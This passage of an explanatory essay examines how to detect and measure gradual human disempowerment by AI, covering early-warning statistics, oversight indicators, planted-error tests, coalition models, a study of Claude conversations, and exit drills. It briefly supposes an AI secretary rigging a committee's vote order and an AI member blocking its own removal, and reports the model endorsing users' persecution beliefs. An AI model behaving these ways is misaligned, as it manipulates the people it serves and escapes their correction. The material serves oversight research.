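These changes are hard to detect in short records. Distinguishing a φ of 0.5 from one of 0.8 with 95% confidence takes nearly 50 measurements from each period. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of Atlantic Ocean currents, a rise in variance became detectable with 50 years of data only after the currents had moved some way towards the tipping point. Detecting the rise in autocorrelation at that stage would have taken about 75 years of data.

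### Missed and false alarms

Looking for early warning signals worked in a three-year experiment on a Wisconsin lake, where researchers added predatory fish until the food web changed. UW-Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* reports that Stephen Carpenter and colleagues found signals of the change in their measurements. But they were monitoring the lake continuously and knew in advance what they would do to it.

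Results from ordinary records are much worse. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from nine lakes, treating plant-like and animal plankton separately. Only four of the 18 cases looked like true critical transitions, the kind of tipping point for which the theory predicts slowing down. Most indicators did no better than chance, even with data processing chosen to favour them. Combining several species helped slightly, and a recent machine learning model did poorly. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* reports that indicators work for some infectious disease systems and fail for others.

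Even a fairly good test would produce many false alarms if real tipping points were rare. If five out of 100 government agencies were approaching one, a test that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 20% of the others would give four correct warnings and 19 false ones. Only about one in six would be correct, and ministers might reasonably start ignoring the warnings.

A correct warning can also come too late. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) used a model of a lake fishery to test whether managers who saw the warning indicators could still prevent a collapse. The indicators rose sharply only once the collapse had begun. If overfishing was the cause, managers could sometimes still stop it, because they could cut fishing quickly. Environmental Research Web (2009) reported that if shoreline building had destroyed the fish's habitat, managers had to start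 restoring it at least 45 years before the collapse. Biggs and colleagues therefore recommended faster political decisions as well as better indicators.

A government can stop buying new AI systems within months, much as fishery managers can quickly cut fishing, but training experienced staff to replace the systems already in use is slower, more like restoring a habitat.

Some warnings come too early to be very useful. *Prolonged Instability Prior to a Regime Shift* found that an ecosystem could remain unstable for about 2,000 years before it settled into a new state, and cautioned that the delay after a signal may be hard to predict. Without a rough date for the shift, people can't tell whether they have time to notice, decide and rebuild.

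### Whether institutions would show the same signs

Gradual disempowerment may not have a tipping point of this kind. If people's chance of regaining control falls smoothly, the slowdown described by the formula need not occur, and the statistics might never show a warning. According to *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, there is also no warning when something forces an ecosystem rapidly into a worse state, when shocks are too large or when measurements are too imprecise. Automating a whole government department in one budget would be a similarly rapid change.

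Financial markets are the nearest thing to an institution with enough data to test for critical slowing down, since they produce thousands of prices a year. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found no such slowing before meltdowns, although variability did rise and might still indicate risk. A court or a ministry might publish only a few annual figures, and change how it calculates them after a reorganisation.

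Data about people sometimes give better warning of a shift than data about nature. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* reviews models that link the two. Adding human behaviour can mute the usual signals from the ecosystem, but in many of the models, social signals predicted the shift more effectively. These results come from simulations, so they give a reason to collect social data but don't show that it works for governments.

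A more basic problem is what to measure. An AI-run tax office might recover from a software fault or a flood of late returns faster than human staff ever did. Its results would vary less and its φ would fall, which in theory indicates a healthier system. Meanwhile, the last people able to run the office without AI might be retiring. Analysts would have to measure how quickly people could resume the work without AI, but few institutions ever test this, so there would be no long record to analyse.

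### Who would notice

Gradual disempowerment may itself weaken people's ability to interpret whatever evidence of it exists. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had used AI did worse than those who had not, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. An official who has never assessed a benefit claim may miss the software's mistakes and so take longer to notice that something is wrong.

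People also judge the present by what they remember. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out that each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so the standard for a healthy sea fell as the stocks shrank. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested this in 2005 by interviewing three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many places where fishing had once been good.

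The same could happen in a ministry. An official might join when AI makes 20% of the decisions and retire when it makes 50%, and her successor might retire when it makes 80%. Each would have seen a rise of 30 percentage points, half of the total change. Archives would preserve the figures, but they would be worse at preserving what it was like to overrule a recommendation and have colleagues take that seriously.

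Later generations might also disagree with earlier ones about what counts as a loss. Few people today miss doing long division for a living, and it would be odd to say they have failed to notice a loss. If citizens in 2080 are content with AI-run courts, that alone wouldn't show whether they have good reasons or have forgotten what they gave up.

Some people who accept the general argument about gradual disempowerment think the decline began before AI. They object that models of the process start with a society whose voters understand public affairs and whose government responds to them. In the OECD's survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, too early for chatbots to have had much effect. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States. After accounting for the views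 of the rich and of interest groups, they found that average citizens' views had almost no independent influence on policy.

Both findings are less bleak than they first appear. The 2023 survey had a much lower response rate, which makes the comparison less certain, and literacy improved in Finland and Denmark. Later researchers found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of Gilens and Page's questions, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway. The objection still matters for the time budget, because if people already struggle to notice problems and governments already respond slowly, 2 years to notice and 3 to decide may be optimistic from the start.

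Institutions are also delegating monitoring to AI, as Anthropic has with code review. AI can check far more than people can and might notice a trend years earlier. It could also compare the present with records from before anyone now at work was born. But two checks help most when they fail in different ways. If one reviewer misses 5% of serious errors and a second, independent reviewer misses 10%, together they miss 0.5%. If both are copies of the same model, they may miss nearly the same errors, so the second may add little.

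People can test an AI monitor without repeating all its work. Inspectors who recheck 300 decisions chosen at random and find no serious mistakes can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the decisions contain one. A handful of people could do this for an agency that makes millions of decisions a year. But they would need to recognise a serious mistake, and inspectors who had learned the job only by watching AI do it might approve its mistakes.

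## Proposals for measuring how reversible the shift still is

If AI decides 90% of the cases in a tax office, that figure measures adoption, or how much of the work AI does. Influence depends on whether people can still change the results, and reversibility depends on how quickly and at what cost they could run the office without AI. Staff who overrule the software every day have plenty of influence, but might be helpless if it stopped preparing the files. It is also possible to have very little influence, because staff approve everything, in an office where they might be able to take over tomorrow.

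*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly separates influence from reversibility. It rates human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and a low rating describes only the situation at the time of the assessment. Most proposed indicators measure adoption or influence, and very few measure reversibility.

### Indicators for the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a long list of indicators, but they admit that many of the systems they want to measure have no outside reference point. Sahoo adds several indicators for government. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux recommends watching trends in how people and AI share decisions. The table groups the main indicators by what they mostly measure.

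| Indicator | Proposed by | Mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Kulveit and colleagues | Adoption |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Kulveit and colleagues | Adoption |
| Share of popular content made mainly by AI | Kulveit and colleagues | Adoption |
| Number of tasks AI has authority over | RAND | Adoption |
| AI spending that nobody supervises | Kulveit and colleagues | Influence |
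| Complexity of legislation | Kulveit and colleagues | Influence |
| How well democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | Kulveit and colleagues | Influence |
| How often people challenge or overrule AI | Sahoo; RAND | Influence |
| Policy drifting away from goals the public has endorsed | Sahoo | Influence |
| How long experts stay in their jobs | Sahoo | Reversibility |
| Whether institutions can coordinate without AI | Sahoo | Reversibility |

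Adoption is the easiest to measure, because companies and statistical offices already collect much of the data. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) draws on figures for investment, firms' use of AI, industrial robots and data centres' electricity use, and concludes that no single indicator is enough. For instance, companies worldwide invested about $252 billion in AI in 2024, but that figure doesn't show which jobs the money automated.

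Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to count AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. Wages and growth can look healthy until late in the process, so a separate figure would help, but it is hard to define. A law firm might earn $10 million a year, pay $1 million for AI, and stand to lose $6 million of business without it. AI's share of revenue would be 10% measured by what the firm pays and 60% measured by what it would lose. If the price of AI halved, the first figure would drop to 5% even though the firm relied on AI as much as before.

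The complexity of legislation is a rough proxy for whether people can understand the law. The US tax code ran to nearly four million words in 2012, by the National Taxpayer Advocate's count, though no AI had written any of it. AI might also make a long law easier for citizens to follow, but they would then be relying on the AI's explanation.

Kulveit and colleagues also recommend tracking how power in one system turns into power in another, for example through AI's role in lobbying. This would help test their argument that the economy, the state and culture drift together, a pattern that separate indicators for each would miss.

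Sahoo's suggestions come closer to measuring reversibility, but some could mislead. One is the median tenure of experts on long-term problems, which Sahoo expects to fall as capacity erodes, but which rises when recruitment stops. In the earlier example of a profession with 30-year careers, eight years without recruits would raise the median from 15 years to 19. The indicator would appear to improve every year as the profession died out, and readers could miss the decline unless the office also published how many people it had hired.

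Another of Sahoo's indicators compares how long people and AI take to decide. An official who needs ten days is ten times slower than software that needs one day. If the software improves and needs only a minute, the official becomes 14,400 times slower, even though the official hasn't changed. The widening gap is a reason to expect pressure to delegate decisions to AI, but it doesn't measure how much people have lost.

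A fall in the number of challenges is also ambiguous, because people may have stopped checking or the AI may be making fewer mistakes. Sahoo warns that an official register of challenges could make matters worse through what the paper calls "legitimacy laundering". Citizens would see that their complaints had been logged and reviewed, but fail to notice that AI did the reviewing and that hardly any complaints succeeded. A register would therefore have to include the success rate and who made each decision.

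### Whether people still check

The LessWrong post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish between uses of AI that give people more power and uses that take it away. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would be pleased to have so much more done for them. Boudreaux told RAND that AI had in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to build. He also writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

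The post recommends supplementing adoption figures with interviews and other studies of how people use AI in a particular job. These studies would check, for example, whether people can predict what the system will do. An artist who can produce the picture she had in mind has more power than one who picks the best of twenty that an AI offers. A commenter compared this with a piano, which lets a composer do far more than a voice alone.

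The most practical suggestion is to test whether human overseers are rubber-stamping AI decisions. Inspectors would slip mistakes into the decisions under review and count how many the overseers catch. Airports already do something similar, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

Such a test would make override rates much more informative. Suppose staff at two offices each overrule 1% of AI decisions. Inspectors plant 100 errors in each office, and the staff catch 80 in the first and 10 in the second. If they spot real errors as often as planted ones, and overrule AI only when it is wrong, then

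AI's error rate = override rate / share of planted errors caught

This gives 1.25% for the first office and 10% for the second. Uncorrected mistakes therefore affect about 0.25% of cases in the first office and 9% in the second, although both have the same override rate.

Another commenter pointed out that planted errors will mostly be kinds that inspectors expect and can easily define. Overseers might also notice a mistake but do nothing for fear of liability, or their organisation might take months to respond. Inspectors could partly address this by tracking each planted error until someone corrects it, and withdrawing it before it harms anybody. The test mainly measures influence, but it is also relevant to reversibility because a person who can't see that a decision is wrong is unlikely to make a better one. However, spotting a mistake in a finished file is easier than preparing the file.

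### Mathematical measures of influence

Some researchers want a general measure that would apply to any person and any machine. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one in 2005 called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can transmit to the future state of the world. If four buttons lead to four different outcomes, the person pressing them has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If an AI assistant rewires the buttons so that they lead to only two outcomes, the person has 1 bit, and if they all lead to the same outcome, the person has 0 bits.

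*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) compares this with measures of which outcomes remain possible. Those measures can miss a person's loss of influence, because the assistant might still be able to bring about all four outcomes when the person no longer can.

However, empowerment doesn't account for what people want. The LessWrong post imagines an AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining what the buttons do. If the remote had a million buttons, each with a different result, its owner would have about 20 bits of empowerment but no way to get anything she wanted. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes the related criticism that a loss measured in bits doesn't show how much less people can achieve by their own standards.

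Alexander Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, does include goals. It averages the value that someone could achieve across many possible goals, weighted by how likely each goal is. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* objects that the score depends on those weights, and that POWER confuses control with luck. A person would score high if good things happened to her whatever she did.

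Measured over a long enough period, empowerment would also reflect reversibility, because it would include actions whose effects come years later, such as training a new tax inspector. But calculating it for a ministry would require listing everything its officials could do over those years and what would follow. These measures are more useful for small simulations, where researchers can list the actions, than for monitoring a government.

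### Moon and Boudreaux's model

Moon and Boudreaux take a more manageable approach and ask whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a decision by agreeing, and minimal if it would stop being decisive as soon as any member left. Their three metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

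AI can erode human agency when organisations remove people from decisions (human disenfranchisement), give AI systems a share in them (AI enfranchisement), or let AI choose which options people see (agenda control).

A committee of five that decides by majority shows how the metrics work. Any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three members from five. The table shows the committee as AI members replace people one at a time.

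| People | AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only | Average number of people in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three, so someone who tracked only their number and size would notice nothing while AI took over the whole committee. The average number of people in a coalition falls by the same 0.6 with each replacement, but the third replacement matters most because it transfers the majority, and with it the ability to win any vote by sticking together, from people to the AI members. If the AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, the two remaining people will no longer affect any result.

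When a committee loses people without replacing them, the number and size of its minimal coalitions change. With three people left, there are three minimal coalitions of two, and with one left, there is a single coalition of one.

Agenda control is harder to detect because five people may still cast every vote. Suppose two members prefer option A to B and B to C, two prefer B to C and C to A, and one prefers C to A and A to B. A then beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. If the committee compares two options and puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can choose the result:

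| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

An AI secretary that set the order could get any of the three, provided it knew the members' preferences and they voted sincerely. Boudreaux worries more about options that AI leaves out, since members would not know they had existed. To account for this, analysts would have to count the AI secretary as a member that must agree to any option before the committee can adopt it.

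Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and propose it as a marker for how far a process is from irreversibility. A committee on which one AI system decides everything fits this description, but so does a committee of five people that requires unanimity. Only all five together can settle anything, so there is one minimal coalition, yet every member has a veto and no AI is involved. EU governments make most of their foreign policy decisions this way. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore a poor marker without their size and composition.

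A unanimity rule can make a loss of control hard to reverse. If an AI system holds one of five seats on a committee, and changing the membership also takes unanimity, the four human members can't remove it unless it votes for its own removal.

The model is probably most useful for measuring reversibility when applied to the decision to remove AI. On the majority-rule committee, three people could expel two AI members, but two people could not expel three. If a human minister appoints the committee, though, she could replace five AI members immediately. People would have no influence on that all-AI committee's ordinary decisions, but they would have a good chance of regaining it.

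Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking coalitions over years, since no single change may look alarming, and suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the coalitions' composition when it measures AI risks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* similarly proposes long-running studies to detect losses of control in armed forces. Coalitions are easiest to count in a court or on a board, which has fixed members and written rules. But a judge who approves everything AI drafts still counts as one human member, so the count needs to be combined with something like planted errors, which test whether the judge catches mistakes.

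### Evidence from real conversations

Most of these indicators are still proposals, but one study has measured a kind of disempowerment on a large scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

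The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which occurs when a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions stop reflecting their own values. A conversation seldom reveals what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for this to happen. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard with only four levels. The screening missed just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

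Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Some users had long exchanges in which Claude agreed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. Others asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and appeared to send the text unchanged.

Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. Users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had taken actions they later disowned, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements. They think all these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Even at the measured rate of conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, a service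 with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them.

The risk was higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% on healthcare and less than 1% on software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, the rate appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of users giving feedback may have changed.

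Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The LessWrong post suggests that people's own reports could help measure disempowerment, but those reports may be unreliable because people may enjoy the conversations that disempower them.

These rates reveal very little about society as a whole. A study of conversations can identify people whom AI has misled, but it can't show whether a ministry still needs its citizens. Sharma and colleagues describe the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural than what they measure. They suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well, but their data don't test this.

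The software figure shows how much the two kinds of loss can differ. Coding looks like one of the safest uses of AI in this study, yet Anthropic has delegated it further than any other work. A programmer who forgets how to code would not count as disempowered unless she needed the skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. That is reasonable for an individual, but the US Navy decided it wanted the skill back because it had to consider losing its satellites.

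### Rules that already require a way back

A direct measure of reversibility would test whether people can take work back from AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise, knowledge and deliberation procedures needed to do so. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that RAND was also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making in organisations that use it. An audit could warn an organisation before it adopts a model, but would be less informative about whether the organisation could later restore human decision-making, which depends at least as much on its staff as on the model.

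The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, insurers and many other financial firms to plan for something similar. When an outside company supplies the technology for a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy that would let it leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house.

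Several of DORA's other requirements would be useful for AI. Exit plans must be "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, and before signing one for a critical function they must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. That contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm switches to a replacement. Firms must also be able to end a contract if it stops the regulator from supervising them effectively.

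These rules will usually cover an AI service that a bank buys. But DORA protects the bank from its supplier and doesn't address whether people can do the work. A bank whose AI assesses loans could comply by arranging to switch to another company's AI or to run a model on its own computers, with no loan officer involved. The European Union's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), a set of technical standards under DORA, requires tests of whether critical functions can continue after a disruption, and a backup AI could pass them.

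Banks' own assessments suggest that leaving a supplier is difficult even without AI. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, collects their ratings of how easily they could replace each outside supplier of a critical function. In the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025), contracts worth about 82% of spending on outsourced critical functions were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. About 95% of those were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so banks had no easy way to do either for roughly 78% of the spending.

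The figures date from the end of 2023 and cover outsourcing of every kind, including cash handling and payments, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. "Difficult" is also a broad category. Only about 9% was impossible to move to another supplier, down from more than 12% a year earlier. Still, the register shows that a regulator can collect a rough measure of reversibility from a whole industry every year. The regulator could add one question about how long a bank's own staff would need to do each job without AI.

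The answers would be more reliable if somebody checked them. A bank might exaggerate the difficulty to avoid an order to change suppliers, or understate it to satisfy its supervisor. An earlier edition of the analysis, ECB (2024), notes that its figures for compliance with outsourcing guidelines rest on the banks' self-assessment. According to Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)*, early inspections under DORA repeatedly found exit strategies that were too generic and untested. Orbiq has some interest in reporting this problem because it offers a template designed to fix it.

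### Switching AI off

The most direct test is to switch AI off for a while and see what people can do. Pedersen and colleagues' colonoscopy trial in effect did this on a small scale, by taking the AI away again and measuring how well the doctors worked without it. Accidents can also serve as tests. In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computers. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments, and restoring the systems took about four months. An organisation could learn something with little effort by recording what its staff can do whenever an AI service fails.

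A planned drill would record how long people took to restore the work, how much output they lost, and how many of them could do the job properly. In an invented example, a benefits office that normally decides 1,000 claims a day with AI switches the AI off for ten working days. Staff decide 100 claims on the first day, while they look for the old forms, and 100 more each day until they reach 600 on the sixth, which is the most they can manage.

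| What the drill records | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to reach 60% of normal output | 6 working days |
| Time to reach 80% of normal output | Not reached |
| Claims decided in ten days | 4,500 out of 10,000 |
| Staff able to decide claims correctly | 60 out of 90 |

The two-week drill delays 5,500 claims, about 2% of the office's yearly total, and the AI can work through them afterwards. The office gets an estimate of how long recovery would take, which it could not get from adoption figures. Each capable employee decides ten claims a day, so the office would need 80 of them to reach 80% of normal output, and it has 60. If training the other 20 takes 18 months, restoring that level of service would take 18 months too. Under the working definition, a government that allowed one year for recovery to 80% would have little chance of success, while one that allowed two years might manage it.

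Repeating the drill would show how reversibility changes over time. For example, AI might decide 90% of claims in both 2027 and 2030, while the number of staff who could decide claims themselves fell from 60 to 25.

Some services are too dangerous to interrupt. A hospital could instead give radiologists a random sample of scans without the AI's findings, then compare their findings with the AI's before anyone treated the patients. This would test the radiologists' skill safely, but it would not reveal practical problems such as missing forms, lost passwords and a shortage of desks.

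Drills in one office at a time can overstate how reversible the shift is, because ten banks could each pass by planning to hire the same 50 retired loan officers. Regulators would occasionally need to test a whole industry at once. Even then, a drill would measure only whether people could do the work without AI, not whether anyone could make the banks give it back to them.

### How firms could game a drill

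In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Firms would have similar reasons to cheat on a drill, because keeping people in practice costs money every year and cheating might cost much less.

The easiest way to cheat on a drill would be to maintain a small team for show. A bank with 200 employees in its loan department could keep 12 of them in practice and send those 12 to every drill, where they would all do well. If inspectors instead picked 20 employees at random, they would expect to get about one of the 12. The bank could also schedule the drill for a quiet week, save up simple cases, or hire temporary staff the month before. All of this would be much harder if inspectors chose the date and the cases as well as the people.

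Employees might use another AI system during the drill, perhaps on their own phones. The bank might also define the function so narrowly that the drill switched off the AI that makes the final decision but not the one that summarises the application. Inspectors would have to trace a case from beginning to end and list every AI system used on it.

Staff can restore normal output within an hour by approving every claim without reading it, so a quick recovery may hide poor decisions. Planted errors would expose this, as would comparing a sample of the decisions with those of experienced assessors from elsewhere.

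Passing a drill could also cause harm, because a bank could use its certificate of reversibility to justify handing more work to AI, including work the drill never covered. Sahoo gives a similar warning about registers of complaints. A certificate should therefore name the function it applies to and expire after a year or two.

How regulators respond to a failed drill will also affect how much firms cheat. If a bad result brings a large fine, managers will look for the cheapest way to avoid one. Regulators could instead fine firms only for concealing results, and require those that fail to train more staff before delegating anything else. A firm would then have less to lose from an honest drill, though it would still have to pay for the training.
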